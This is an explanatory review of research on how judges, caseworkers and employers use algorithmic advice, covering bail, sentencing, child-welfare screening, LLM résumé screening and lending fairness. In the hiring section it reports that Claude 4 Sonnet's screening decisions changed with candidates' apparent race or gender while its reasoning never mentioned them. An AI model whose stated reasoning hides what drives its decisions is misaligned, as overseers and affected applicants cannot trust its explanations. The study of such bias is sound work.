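Most of the racial difference in the law's effect came from differences between judges, though a few judges may have taken the advice for White defendants and rejected it for Black ones. When Albright accounted for differences in how each judge responded to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less, for defendants of both races. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, while in a handful more than 30% were.

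An invented example shows how this can create a gap. A rural judge and a city judge each grant lenient bail to 30% of defendants, regardless of race. After the law, the rural judge raises this to 50% and the city judge to 35%, again regardless of race. If 80% of White defendants but only 30% of Black defendants appear before the rural judge, lenient bail rises to 47% for White defendants (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 35) and 39.5% for Black defendants (0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 35). The gap grows from zero to 7.5 points, although neither judge treats anyone differently by race. The state would have to close it by getting the city judge to respond more to the law, not by training judges to be impartial.

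Albright suggests that the recommendation may give judges less political cover in more racially mixed places. In the blame example, if the recommendation cut the judge's expected blame only from 10 to 8, the judge would still set bail. The data fit this explanation but also others. The link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once Albright controlled for whether the county was rural, so something else about cities could be responsible.

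The racial difference itself is fairly well supported, though its size is uncertain. The estimate is about 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 15, and the data from before the law cover less than three months. Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same law also traced the change in racial disparities to differences between courts. The 2025 version of Albright's paper leaves the racial comparison out of its main text.

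As with the skin-disease aid, both groups gained, but the gap between them grew. Among Black defendants covered by the recommendation, about nine more in every 100 avoided money bail. Repealing the law would have made the two groups' outcomes nearly equal again, but it would also have taken away this gain.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's reform came later in the criminal process, after conviction. In July 2002 the state added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for people convicted of nonviolent felonies such as drug offences, theft and fraud. The state wanted to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. The guidelines recommended diverting those who scored below a cut-off to another punishment, and the judge made the final decision. The score included age but not race.

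In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) tested whether the risk score influenced judges by comparing people just on either side of the cut-off for diversion, who should be alike in most other ways. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the score did influence judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

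Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the reform, using about 64,700 convictions from fiscal years 2001 to 2004. Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low scores. These changes cancelled out, so total incarceration did not fall, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time.

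The state intended a separate tool for sex offenders solely to allow longer sentences for those with high scores, but the tool reduced sentences for sex offenders overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores gave lenient judges political protection, the same mechanism Albright proposes for Kentucky.

### Departures by age and by race

Judges departed most clearly from the nonviolent risk score when the defendant was young. The score rated young people as riskier because they reoffend more often. But courts have traditionally been more lenient with young defendants because they consider them less to blame. The table shows how outcomes changed for young defendants relative to older ones.

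| | What happened | If judges had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

The reform harmed young defendants, but judges used their discretion to prevent most of the harm that strict compliance would have caused. Their discretion also limited what the tool could achieve, since age is one of the best predictors of crime.

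Overriding this particular score probably did little harm. Stevenson and Doleac report in their *Online Appendix* (2023) that, when comparing a randomly chosen person who went on to reoffend with one who did not, the reoffender had the higher score only 57.9% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A modern machine-learning model that they built with more data, including race, reached only 59.1%, so better software would not have helped much.

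Judges' departures from the score also differed by race. The appendix compares people sentenced in the two years after the reform who had the same risk score, recommended sentence under the guidelines and judge. Black defendants' sentences were about 12% longer than those of otherwise similar defendants, and young defendants' sentences were about 23% shorter than those of older ones. This comparison does not establish that the reform caused the racial difference, because Virginia's judges had sentenced Black defendants more harshly before it.

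Across the state, the reform had no detectable effect on racial disparities, but the estimates are imprecise. With six years of data, the 95% confidence interval for the change in Black defendants' sentences, relative to White defendants', runs from about 2% shorter to 15% longer. Racial disparities increased in the courts where the low-risk label made judges most lenient, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient towards White defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

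Making the advice binding would not have solved this. Stevenson and Doleac's simulations suggest that full compliance might have slightly increased racial disparities, although this result is not robust. The journal version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), concludes that strict adherence would have meant less incarceration but longer sentences for young people. The reduction depends on the sentence assumed for each group. In four alternative simulations in the appendix, the change in incarceration ranges from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 5.

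### Advice that cannot widen a gap

Before it introduces a tool, a state might still want to know whether judges could use it to increase a disparity. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023, revised 2025) identifies the kind of advice that would rule this out. It uses three definitions, in which x is a defendant's type (such as age and criminal record) and a is the defendant's group.

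- The human policy, π_H(x, a), is the probability that the judge decides in the defendant's favour without any advice.
- The algorithm's policy, π_A(x, a), is the probability that the algorithm recommends.
- The compliance function, c(x, a), is 1 if the judge follows the advice for defendants of that type and group, and 0 if not.

The final decision matches the risk tool's recommendation when the judge follows it, and is otherwise the decision the judge would have made without the tool. A developer can estimate how judges decide without the tool from past decisions, but nobody can observe when judges follow its recommendations until it is in use, and by then it may already have done harm.

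Ge and colleagues measure fairness by equal opportunity. For any policy π, the gap α(π) is the difference between the two groups in the share of deserving people who get a favourable decision. Group 1 is the group that the judge already favours. The algorithm is "compliance-robustly fair" if no compliance function, however perverse, makes α(π_C) larger than α(π_H). Theorem 1 states that this holds if and only if

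1. α(π_A) ≤ α(π_H)
2. π_H(x, 0) ≤ π_A(x, 0) for every type x
3. π_A(x, 1) ≤ π_H(x, 1) for every type x

The advice must never be harsher than the judge towards anyone in the disadvantaged group or more lenient than the judge towards anyone in the favoured group, and the gap between the groups must not widen if the judge follows all of the advice.

If the advice meets conditions 2 and 3, following any part of it can only raise group 0's rate or lower group 1's, so group 1's lead cannot grow. Condition 1 prevents the advice from creating a larger gap in the opposite direction. If the advice breaks condition 3 for some type of defendant, a judge could widen the gap by following it only for group 1 defendants of that type. The same argument applies to condition 2 and group 0.

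Suppose there is only one type of defendant, and judges release 50% of group 0 and 70% of group 1. The table compares two algorithms that are both perfectly fair on their own. One recommends releasing 80% of each group and the other 60%.

| Judges follow the advice for | 80% advice: released, group 0 / 1 | Gap | 60% advice: released, group 0 / 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% / 70% | 20 points | 50% / 70% | 20 points |
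| Group 0 only | 80% / 70% | 10 points | 60% / 70% | 10 points |
| Group 1 only | 50% / 80% | 30 points | 50% / 60% | 10 points |
| Both groups | 80% / 80% | none | 60% / 60% | none |

Judges who follow the 80% advice only for defendants in group 1 widen the gap from 20 points to 30, but the 60% advice cannot widen it, no matter when judges follow it. The result also holds if judges follow the advice only some of the time or choose a figure between the advice and their own view.

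The guarantee has a drawback, which is clearest in the third row. Under the 80% advice, nobody is worse off than before, and ten more people in every 100 of group 1 go home. Under the 60% advice, ten fewer do and nobody in group 0 gains, so the gap shrinks only because group 1 does worse.

Kentucky's recommendation would have failed the test, because the state recommended lenient bail for White defendants far more often than judges had been granting it. To pass, the state could not have recommended more leniency towards White defendants than judges already showed, which would have defeated much of the law's purpose. The two groups' rates of lenient bail were also almost equal before the reform, and Ge and colleagues prove that if a judge is already perfectly fair, the only advice guaranteed not to widen the gap is to keep making the same decisions as before.

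### Conflicts with ordinary fairness and accuracy

Advice can meet these three conditions without being fair by itself, and sometimes advice that is fair by itself cannot improve accuracy. Suppose that 50% of group 0 and 70% of group 1 would stay out of trouble if released, and that nobody can predict which members of each group would do so. A judge estimates these chances at 48% and 70%. An algorithm that is fair by itself must give both groups the same figure. The best single figure is 60%, which is wrong by ten points for each group. The judge is wrong by only two points for one group, so following the algorithm would make the judge's estimates worse.

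An algorithm that gives the true figures, 50% and 70%, does better. It fails the ordinary fairness test by 20 points, but it is more accurate than the judge and narrows the judge's gap from 22 points to 20. It also cannot widen that gap, whichever of its recommendations the judge follows. Ge and colleagues prove that such conflicts can occur and conclude that it may be better not to require an advisory algorithm to be fair in isolation. The conflict disappears when the most accurate policy is fair. Then, if the judge is biased and makes errors that advice meeting the conditions can correct, some algorithm can be fair, robust and more accurate than the judge.

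This conclusion is convincing if the judge's existing decisions are the right baseline. Someone who thinks the 22-point gap is itself unjust may not be satisfied with a guarantee that it won't widen.

### A simulation with 170 judges

Ge and colleagues tested the idea on Virginia's sentencing records. They used 15,106 cases from before the reform to model when each judge would reduce a sentence below the guidelines. They then used 7,327 cases from 2003 and 2004 to model when judges complied with the real tool, and simulated how 170 judges would have used other tools. They counted defendants as deserving if they did not reoffend within three years, and grouped them as Black or White.

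With the most accurate algorithm, 54% of judges became less fair than they would have been without advice. An algorithm that was fair in isolation improved fairness and accuracy on average, but 14% of judges became less fair and 27% less accurate. With the compliance-robust algorithm, only two of the 170 judges became less fair, both negligibly, and almost all became more accurate.

The simulation assumes that judges would have complied with each new tool in the same way as they did with the real one. The robust algorithm's guarantee does not depend on this assumption, but it does require a good model of each judge. If the estimates of a judge's rates are off by up to ε, the algorithm guarantees only that the gap will be no more than 4ε wider than before. An error of five percentage points would allow the gap to grow by up to 20 points, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless for a judge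 whose gap is small.

In simulations, Ge and colleagues find that Virginia's real tool made nearly every judge less fair and less accurate. They present this as consistent with Stevenson and Doleac, but that study found no detectable change in racial disparities across the state. The two studies measure different things, since their study looks at reduced sentences among people who did not reoffend. Ge and colleagues also rely on models of the judges and lack the comparison group of ineligible defendants that Stevenson and Doleac used. Stevenson and Doleac's estimate is more reliable for the effect of the actual reform.

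A real court would struggle to adopt the robust algorithm. In the simulation, it is a separate table for each judge, with entries that depend on the defendant's race. A judge could get different advice about two defendants with the same record because one is Black. This would face the same legal obstacle as race-specific prices on Airbnb. Advice that ignored race could still meet the conditions, but only if, for every type of defendant, it fell between the judge's rates for Black and White defendants. That is impossible if the judge favours White defendants of one type and Black defendants of another.

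### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Discretion can also reduce a racial disparity. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to investigate reports that a child may be neglected or abused. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) draws on four years of these decisions and interviews with the workers.

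If the score alone had decided which reports to investigate, the investigation rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than for White children. With workers making the decisions, the difference was 9 points. Workers said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what the algorithm could not take into account.

County officials called the research "hypothetical" because workers can always override the tool, the Associated Press reported in 2022. That is true of the 20-point figure, since the county never let the score decide by itself. But the objection doesn't undermine the finding that workers' overrides narrowed the disparity in the scores. The county later sent the researchers an updated dataset, and the main results held when they repeated the analysis.

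In Allegheny, Cheng and colleagues mainly compared workers using the score with the score alone, while in Kentucky, Albright compared judges before and after they received a recommendation. A tool can look good by one comparison and bad by the other. For example, Virginia's young defendants fared much better than they would have if judges had always followed the score, but worse than they had before the score existed. The 9-point figure therefore does not show whether Allegheny's tool made investigations more or less equal than they would have been without it.

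A smaller disparity is also not necessarily better for the children. An investigation can be frightening and intrusive for a family that has done nothing wrong, but a child in danger may need one. Judging whether the workers' overrides helped would require knowing what happened to the children whose high scores they disregarded, and the county cannot observe what an investigation would have found if it never carried one out.

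### Evidence from a randomised trial

The Kentucky and Virginia studies compare different periods, so other changes could have affected their results. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge saw a risk assessment before setting bail. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, which Albright describes as a set of weights for nine risk factors, in use in more than 40 counties.

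Imai and colleagues published preliminary results in 2023 in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Seeing the assessment had little overall effect on judges' decisions or defendants' later behaviour, and little effect on racial differences in the decisions. Some evidence suggested that the assessment made judges more lenient towards women, and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

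In a further analysis in 2025, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm's recommendations did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made the decisions less accurate. This weakens the case for making the recommendations binding to stop judges from following them selectively, at least with this tool.

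The trial is the best evidence on whether a score changes decisions within one court. But it covers a single county, so it could not have detected the main problem in Kentucky, where the gap grew because judges in different counties responded differently to the same recommendation. Judges in the trial also saw the assessment in some cases and not in others. If they learned from it which facts to look for, they may have looked for those facts in every case, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was.

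## Hiring tools and the employers who use them

Nobody had debiased the risk scores that judges used in Kentucky and Virginia, but in hiring, some researchers have debiased a tool and then measured whom people chose with its help. Simple instructions can remove a language model's bias in a basic test, but the bias may return in a more realistic one. Fairer rankings and advice change people's choices, although some gaps remain. Almost none of these studies track whether candidates were hired.

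### Instructions against bias

Some employers use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to decide which applicants to interview. The usual bias test gives the model identical résumés under names that suggest a Black or a White candidate, or a man or a woman. The measured bias is the difference in how often the model selects each version for an interview. Requiring that difference to be zero is a strict form of demographic parity, because the candidates are equally qualified by design.

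The easiest way to debias an AI résumé screener is to tell it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this on 111 real résumés from information technology, using four instructions that ranged from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. When the rest of the prompt was simple, the instructions kept racial gaps, averaged across the four versions, to no more than about two percentage points in all four of the open models tested, whose internal workings anyone can download and change.

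They then kept the instructions and added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the measurable gaps, but they returned for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that rule, so the researchers tested the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead and found a gap. Every gap favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

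The cause of the gaps is unclear. Meta's description of its culture praises diversity, but the gaps stayed about the same size after the researchers deleted that praise. Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the cause either. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Hiding names would not be enough to remove the gaps, because the open models also favoured candidates who listed a historically Black college over those who listed a comparable, mostly White one.

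Karvonen and Marks had more success with editing the open models' internal calculations. A language model turns text into vectors, and the researchers found a race direction and a gender direction among them by comparing the average vectors for each group, much as Wang and colleagues did for college majors. Let u be such a direction, scaled to length 1, and b the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. The edit replaces each vector v with

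v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

If the group averages along the direction are 5 and 1, the edit moves every vector to the midpoint, 3. In the realistic prompts, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. An employer cannot use the method on a commercial model it can access only through the developer's servers.

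Real screening may produce smaller gaps than these. The prompts generally had no detailed job description, and Karvonen and Marks cite a large earlier study that included descriptions and found gaps of only 1 to 2 points. But their main finding does not depend on the size of the gaps. As in Amsterdam, a correction that worked on the test cases failed on different ones, which is a form of distribution shift.

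### Benchmarks and realistic tasks

Developers often compare models on standard bias benchmarks, which are further from real use than a résumé test. One benchmark uses sentences about people such as a doctor and a secretary to test whether a model identifies whom a pronoun refers to more accurately when the answer fits a gender stereotype.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared three such tests with three writing tasks based on realistic use, which they call RUTEd evaluations (for "realistic use and tangible effects"). The models wrote bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users and exercises for English learners, all about people in 40 occupations. The researchers then measured three things:

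- neutrality, the average distance from an even split between men and women in each occupation
- skew, the extent to which one gender dominates across all occupations
- stereotype, the extent to which people's genders match the stereotype for their occupation

A model that wrote only about female nurses and male engineers, in equal numbers, would show no skew but get the worst possible scores for neutrality and stereotype.

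Among three sizes of the model Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three benchmarks. In the writing tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. Four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM showed a similar pattern. Results also varied between writing tasks, so a model that did well on stories did not necessarily do well on exercises.

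Nine related comparisons among three models are weak evidence. The models are also old, and none of the tasks involved hiring. Still, the result agrees with that of Karvonen and Marks, and together they give employers good reason to test a screener with their own prompts, vacancies and typical résumés.

### Newer models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the name test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using 24,024 Black–White pairs for each. They gave each model the job title, employer, location and date of a real vacancy, along with a candidate's profile, and asked whether to offer a phone interview. The table shows the models with the largest gaps and the four released in 2026. Positive numbers mean the model favoured White candidates or men.

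| Model | Released | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
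| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Across 24,024 pairs of candidates, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White candidate in 953 and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in acceptance rates. Gao and colleagues note that this exceeds the 1.6-point gap that a field experiment found among 108 large American employers. The comparison is less informative than it looks, because GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of all candidates. In relative terms, White-sounding names raised its acceptances by about 2%, compared with 50% in Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, but it rejected Black candidates about a quarter more often than White ones.

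None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White candidates or men. Gao and colleagues think developers' efforts to teach models acceptable behaviour first reversed the bias and then moved it closer to zero. Such a reversal would resemble the possible overcorrection in Amsterdam, but the evidence for it comes from a single 2023 model.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, also found little or no bias in four models when they changed the names on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. The names suggested race or ethnicity or, in the case of Indian surnames, caste. So recent models do well on the name test. But Gao and colleagues did not include a description of the company's culture or a top-10% rule, so their results do not show whether the 2026 models would pass the harder test.

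A fair screener also has to recognise good candidates. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) created pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better-qualified candidate 96% of the time, but many models scored below 95%. When the candidates were equally qualified, the models often picked one even though they could decline to choose. In some occupations, such as software engineering, some models favoured Black and female candidates. This partly answers Narayanan's complaint that nobody has independently tested whether hiring tools work, but a person who lists more of the requested qualifications will not necessarily do the job better.

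Employers may have to defend their screening tools in court. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

### Fairer rankings

Many hiring sites rank candidates and leave the choice to the employer. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested whether a fairer ranking leads employers to choose more women. They took three lists of workers from TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women. They asked 1,079 online crowd workers to act as employers and pick four people, in order of preference, for each of three jobs.

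Some participants saw TaskRabbit's own order, in which most of the women were in the bottom half. Others saw either a random order or a fair order that put the women in second, fourth and sixth place. Everyone could see each candidate's name, number of completed tasks, reviews and reliability. Women made up 30% of every list, and the table shows their share of the choices.

| | First choice, TaskRabbit order | First choice, fair order | All four choices, TaskRabbit order | All four choices, fair order |
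|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 32.9% |

Sühr and colleagues' figures indicate that employers' gender preferences still affected whom they chose under fair ranking, but did not make the ranking less effective. The paper concludes that fair ranking is less effective where such preferences persist, as for moving jobs, yet women gained the most in those jobs by both measures. With the fair order, women's share of first choices was nearly the same in all three jobs, though their share of the four choices was still lower for moving. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that men were the minority, the fair order gave men 30.9% of the choices for moving, more than women had received. Men did worse than women in the other two jobs.

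Candidates' records made a larger difference. On one list, the men had completed far more tasks than the women, and the fair order raised women's share of the four choices for moving jobs from 16.5% to only 18.4%. On another list, where hardly anyone had completed any tasks, the fair order raised it from 11.9% to 21.6%. Experience is a good reason to choose someone, but it partly reflects past rankings, since workers near the bottom of a list get fewer jobs. Repeated use of a fair order might improve women's records, but a single-round experiment cannot show this.

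Much of the gain came from simply dropping TaskRabbit's order. With a random order, women received 27.3% of the four choices for moving, close to the 28.5% they received under the fair order.

The researchers deliberately chose lists in which women ranked low, so the average effect on a real site would probably be smaller. Nobody was actually hired, and participants had little at stake beyond a promised bonus of 15 cents, which all approved participants received. In a sample of participants' longer comments, about 12% said they had deliberately balanced men and women on their own initiative.

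### Hiding gender from the tool

Developers often leave gender out of a model's data to prevent bias. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that this can backfire when a person who knows the candidate's gender makes the final decision. In an invented example, an employer estimates how applicants would score on a work test. She believes men average 70 and women 60, but the true averages are 71 and 69.

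1. Without a tool, she relies on her beliefs. Her estimates are 70 and 60, a gap of 10 points.
2. A gender-blind tool, based on many past applicants and equal numbers of men and women, tells her that similar applicants average 70. She had expected 65, so she raises both estimates by 5, to 75 and 65. The tool told her nothing about the difference between men and women, so the gap is still 10.
3. A tool that uses gender tells her that similar men average 71 and similar women 69. She adopts these figures, and the gap falls to 2.

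| | Gender-blind tool | Tool that uses gender |
|---|---|---|
| Gap if the tool decides alone | 0 | 2 |
| Gap if the employer decides with the tool's help | 10 | 2 |

Hiding gender removes the gap if the tool decides alone, but leaves the employer's whole bias in place if she decides. With fewer past applicants, she would move only part of the way towards the data. In the model's simplest case, her gap after seeing separate figures for men and women is

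gap = (1 − w) × believed gap + w × true gap

w = (n/2)τ² / (σ² + (n/2)τ²)

where n is the number of past applicants, σ² is the variance of scores within each group, and τ² measures how unsure she is about the group averages. If w is one half, the gap is 6 points. If she is completely certain of her beliefs, τ² and w are both zero and no amount of data will change her mind.

The argument depends on three conditions. The employer must exaggerate the true difference, because someone who underestimates it would widen the gap after learning the facts. Her bias must also be a mistaken belief, since accurate averages will not change the mind of someone who prefers to hire men. Finally, the data must be accurate. If the past scores came from managers who marked women down, a tool that used gender would pass on their bias.

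Gillis and colleagues cite a related finding from real hiring. Agan and Starr (2018) found that racial discrimination in callbacks increased under rules that stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Employers may have replaced the missing information with assumptions about race. This finding does not directly test the model, because the rules hid criminal records but left clues to race in place.

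Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment, though not about hiring. They asked 1,241 people to predict how others had done on a six-question maths test, and paid them for accuracy. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of a comparison group. Some saw an average for men and women combined, while others saw one for only the test-taker's gender.

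Women had done better than men overall, but participants who saw combined averages predicted lower scores for women. Those who saw separate averages predicted about the same scores for both. This result, which Gillis and colleagues call preliminary, seems to support the model.

But this result holds only when the researchers weight the profiles to match the real test-takers, among whom women had less education than men. When they compared men and women with a similar mix of ages and education, participants given combined averages rated the two about equally, and those given separate averages rated women higher. So participants misjudged how education related to maths scores for each gender, but were not biased against women with similar profiles. The model concerns people who differ only by group. In the comparison closest to that, using gender widened the gap between predictions for men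 and women but made the predictions more accurate.

### Fair and unfair advice for professionals

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, created a situation close to the one Gillis and colleagues describe. Their tool ignored gender, but the people using it could see each applicant's gender. They recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking from Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or taken part in a lending game, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

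One group of professionals decided alone. Another got advice from a fair AI, which the researchers had trained without data on gender or nationality. The rest got advice from a generic AI, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair AI no more than the generic one, and followed neither very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's advice.

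| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear bias | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The researchers had worried that people would cancel the benefit of a fair AI by overriding it to suit their own preferences. Participants did favour the kinds of applicant they had said they preferred, but they did so to the same degree whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. Overriding therefore limited the fair AI's benefit but did not cancel it. Ge and colleagues proved that even fair advice can widen a gap if people follow it selectively, but that did not happen for gender here.

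The results only partly fit the model of Gillis and colleagues. The model predicts that a tool which ignores a trait will not change people's bias about that trait. This happened with nationality, but the gender bias disappeared. The researchers told participants that the fair AI treated gender as irrelevant, which may have prompted participants to do the same.

Debiasing the tool was still worthwhile. Despite the warning, professionals using the generic AI went from favouring women to favouring men, so their review did not protect applicants from a biased tool. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

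An AI's explanations may not help people recognise which of its guesses are wrong. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga summarises an experiment by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues in which people checked an AI's guesses about whether short biographies described teachers or professors. People overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she" instead of words about the work, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

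### Recruiters on a Danish job site

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, using data on 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. The recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system that nobody had debiased has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, whom they can consider or skip.

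The researchers measured demographic parity as the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted, divided by the share of men. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and 0.8 means that women were 20% less likely than men to be contacted. To calculate the ratio for the AI alone, they assumed that Jobindex would contact the same number of people for each vacancy as the recruiter actually did, but would take the AI's top recommendations.

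| | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who considered the recommendations | 0.854 |
| – candidates they took from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – candidates they found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together are "more than the sum of its parts". The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests, because recruiters decided when to use the AI, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy looked. The AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.699 overall and 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters considered them, so the ratio must have been about 0.68 where recruiters skipped them. The two sets of vacancies therefore differed by about 0.03 on the AI's recommendations alone. The advantage of combining recruiters with AI is only 0.04, so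 most of it could come from the kinds of vacancy involved.

The finding that recruiters chose more equally than the AI is more secure, because it holds within both sets of vacancies. The reason for the difference is unclear. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may aim for diversity, consciously or not. But Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters, so they would have to guess from the rest of the CV. The AI may also have learned from choices that recruiters made before Jobindex hid this information.

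A ratio below 1 does not prove discrimination either, because the comparison includes everyone in the database, qualified or not. If most vacancies were for electricians, a fair recruiter would contact more men. Kaya and Bogers partly address this by comparing men and women within 87 job categories, and still find a gap in men's favour in about 85% of them. In childcare, for example, women supplied 64% of the CVs but had a ratio of only 0.73. The categories are broad, so differences in qualifications within them could explain some of the gaps.

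### From a shortlist to a job

The two studies of professionals found different effects of human review. Jobindex's recruiters ended up with a smaller gender gap than their AI, while the Italian and German professionals picked up the generic AI's bias against women. Differences between the settings could explain this. The Danish recruiters could not see gender and could search for other candidates. The Italian and German professionals saw each applicant's gender, along with the AI's grade for it, and had to choose one of two people. Hiding gender from the recruiter as well as the tool also removes the problem that Gillis and colleagues describe, because an employer cannot apply a belief about women to someone whose gender she does not know, though the problem may return at the interview.

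None of these studies shows who got a lasting job. The tests of language models end with a yes or no, and the ranking experiment ends with a hypothetical choice. Gaudeul and colleagues came closest to a hire, but the "wage" was worth about €4.30 and the applicants had already done the work. Jobindex knows that about 15% of the people its recruiters contact respond positively, 14% respond negatively and the rest do not reply, but it does not know who is hired.

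The missing steps could change the result considerably. Suppose women are contacted at 0.854 times the rate of men, as at Jobindex, and respond equally often. If employers then interview women who respond at 90% of the rate for men, and hire those they interview at 90% of the rate for men, women's chance of a job is 0.854 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.69 times that of men. Later steps could instead close the gap. Applicants may also respond to a tool by training more or less, an effect that arises in lending too.

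Companies could measure more of their tools' effects on hiring than they have published. LinkedIn ran a trial of the same kind of fair ranking that Sühr and colleagues used. According to their paper, LinkedIn evaluated business measures but not whether the ranking led to more equal hiring.

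## Lending under fairness rules

Much of a loan's effect on a borrower comes after the bank approves it, because repaying improves the borrower's credit record and defaulting damages it. A fairness rule that makes a bank lend more to a disadvantaged group can therefore leave that group with worse credit than before. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) worked out mathematically when this happens and supported their results with a simulation on American credit scores. No bank appears to have tested this on its customers.

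### What a loan does to a credit score

In the model, a bank sees each applicant's credit score and lends to everyone above a threshold, which it can set separately for each group. A borrower with score x repays with probability ρ(x). In the simulation, repaying raises the borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so the expected change is

Δ(x) = 75 × ρ(x) − 150 × (1 − ρ(x))

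Borrowers who repay 60% of the time lose 15 points on average (45 − 60), and those who repay 80% of the time gain 30 (60 − 30). Borrowers break even at a repayment rate of two in three.

The average change for a whole group j is

Δμ_j = Σ π_j(x) × τ_j(x) × Δ(x)

where the sum runs over all scores, π_j(x) is the share of the group with score x, and τ_j(x) is the share of those people who get a loan. People without a loan add nothing to the sum, because the model assumes that a refusal leaves their score unchanged.

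A lending policy causes improvement if Δμ, the change in a group's average score, is positive, and active harm if it is negative. The policy causes relative harm if Δμ is lower than it would be if the bank only maximised profit, so a group can suffer relative harm even while its average score rises.

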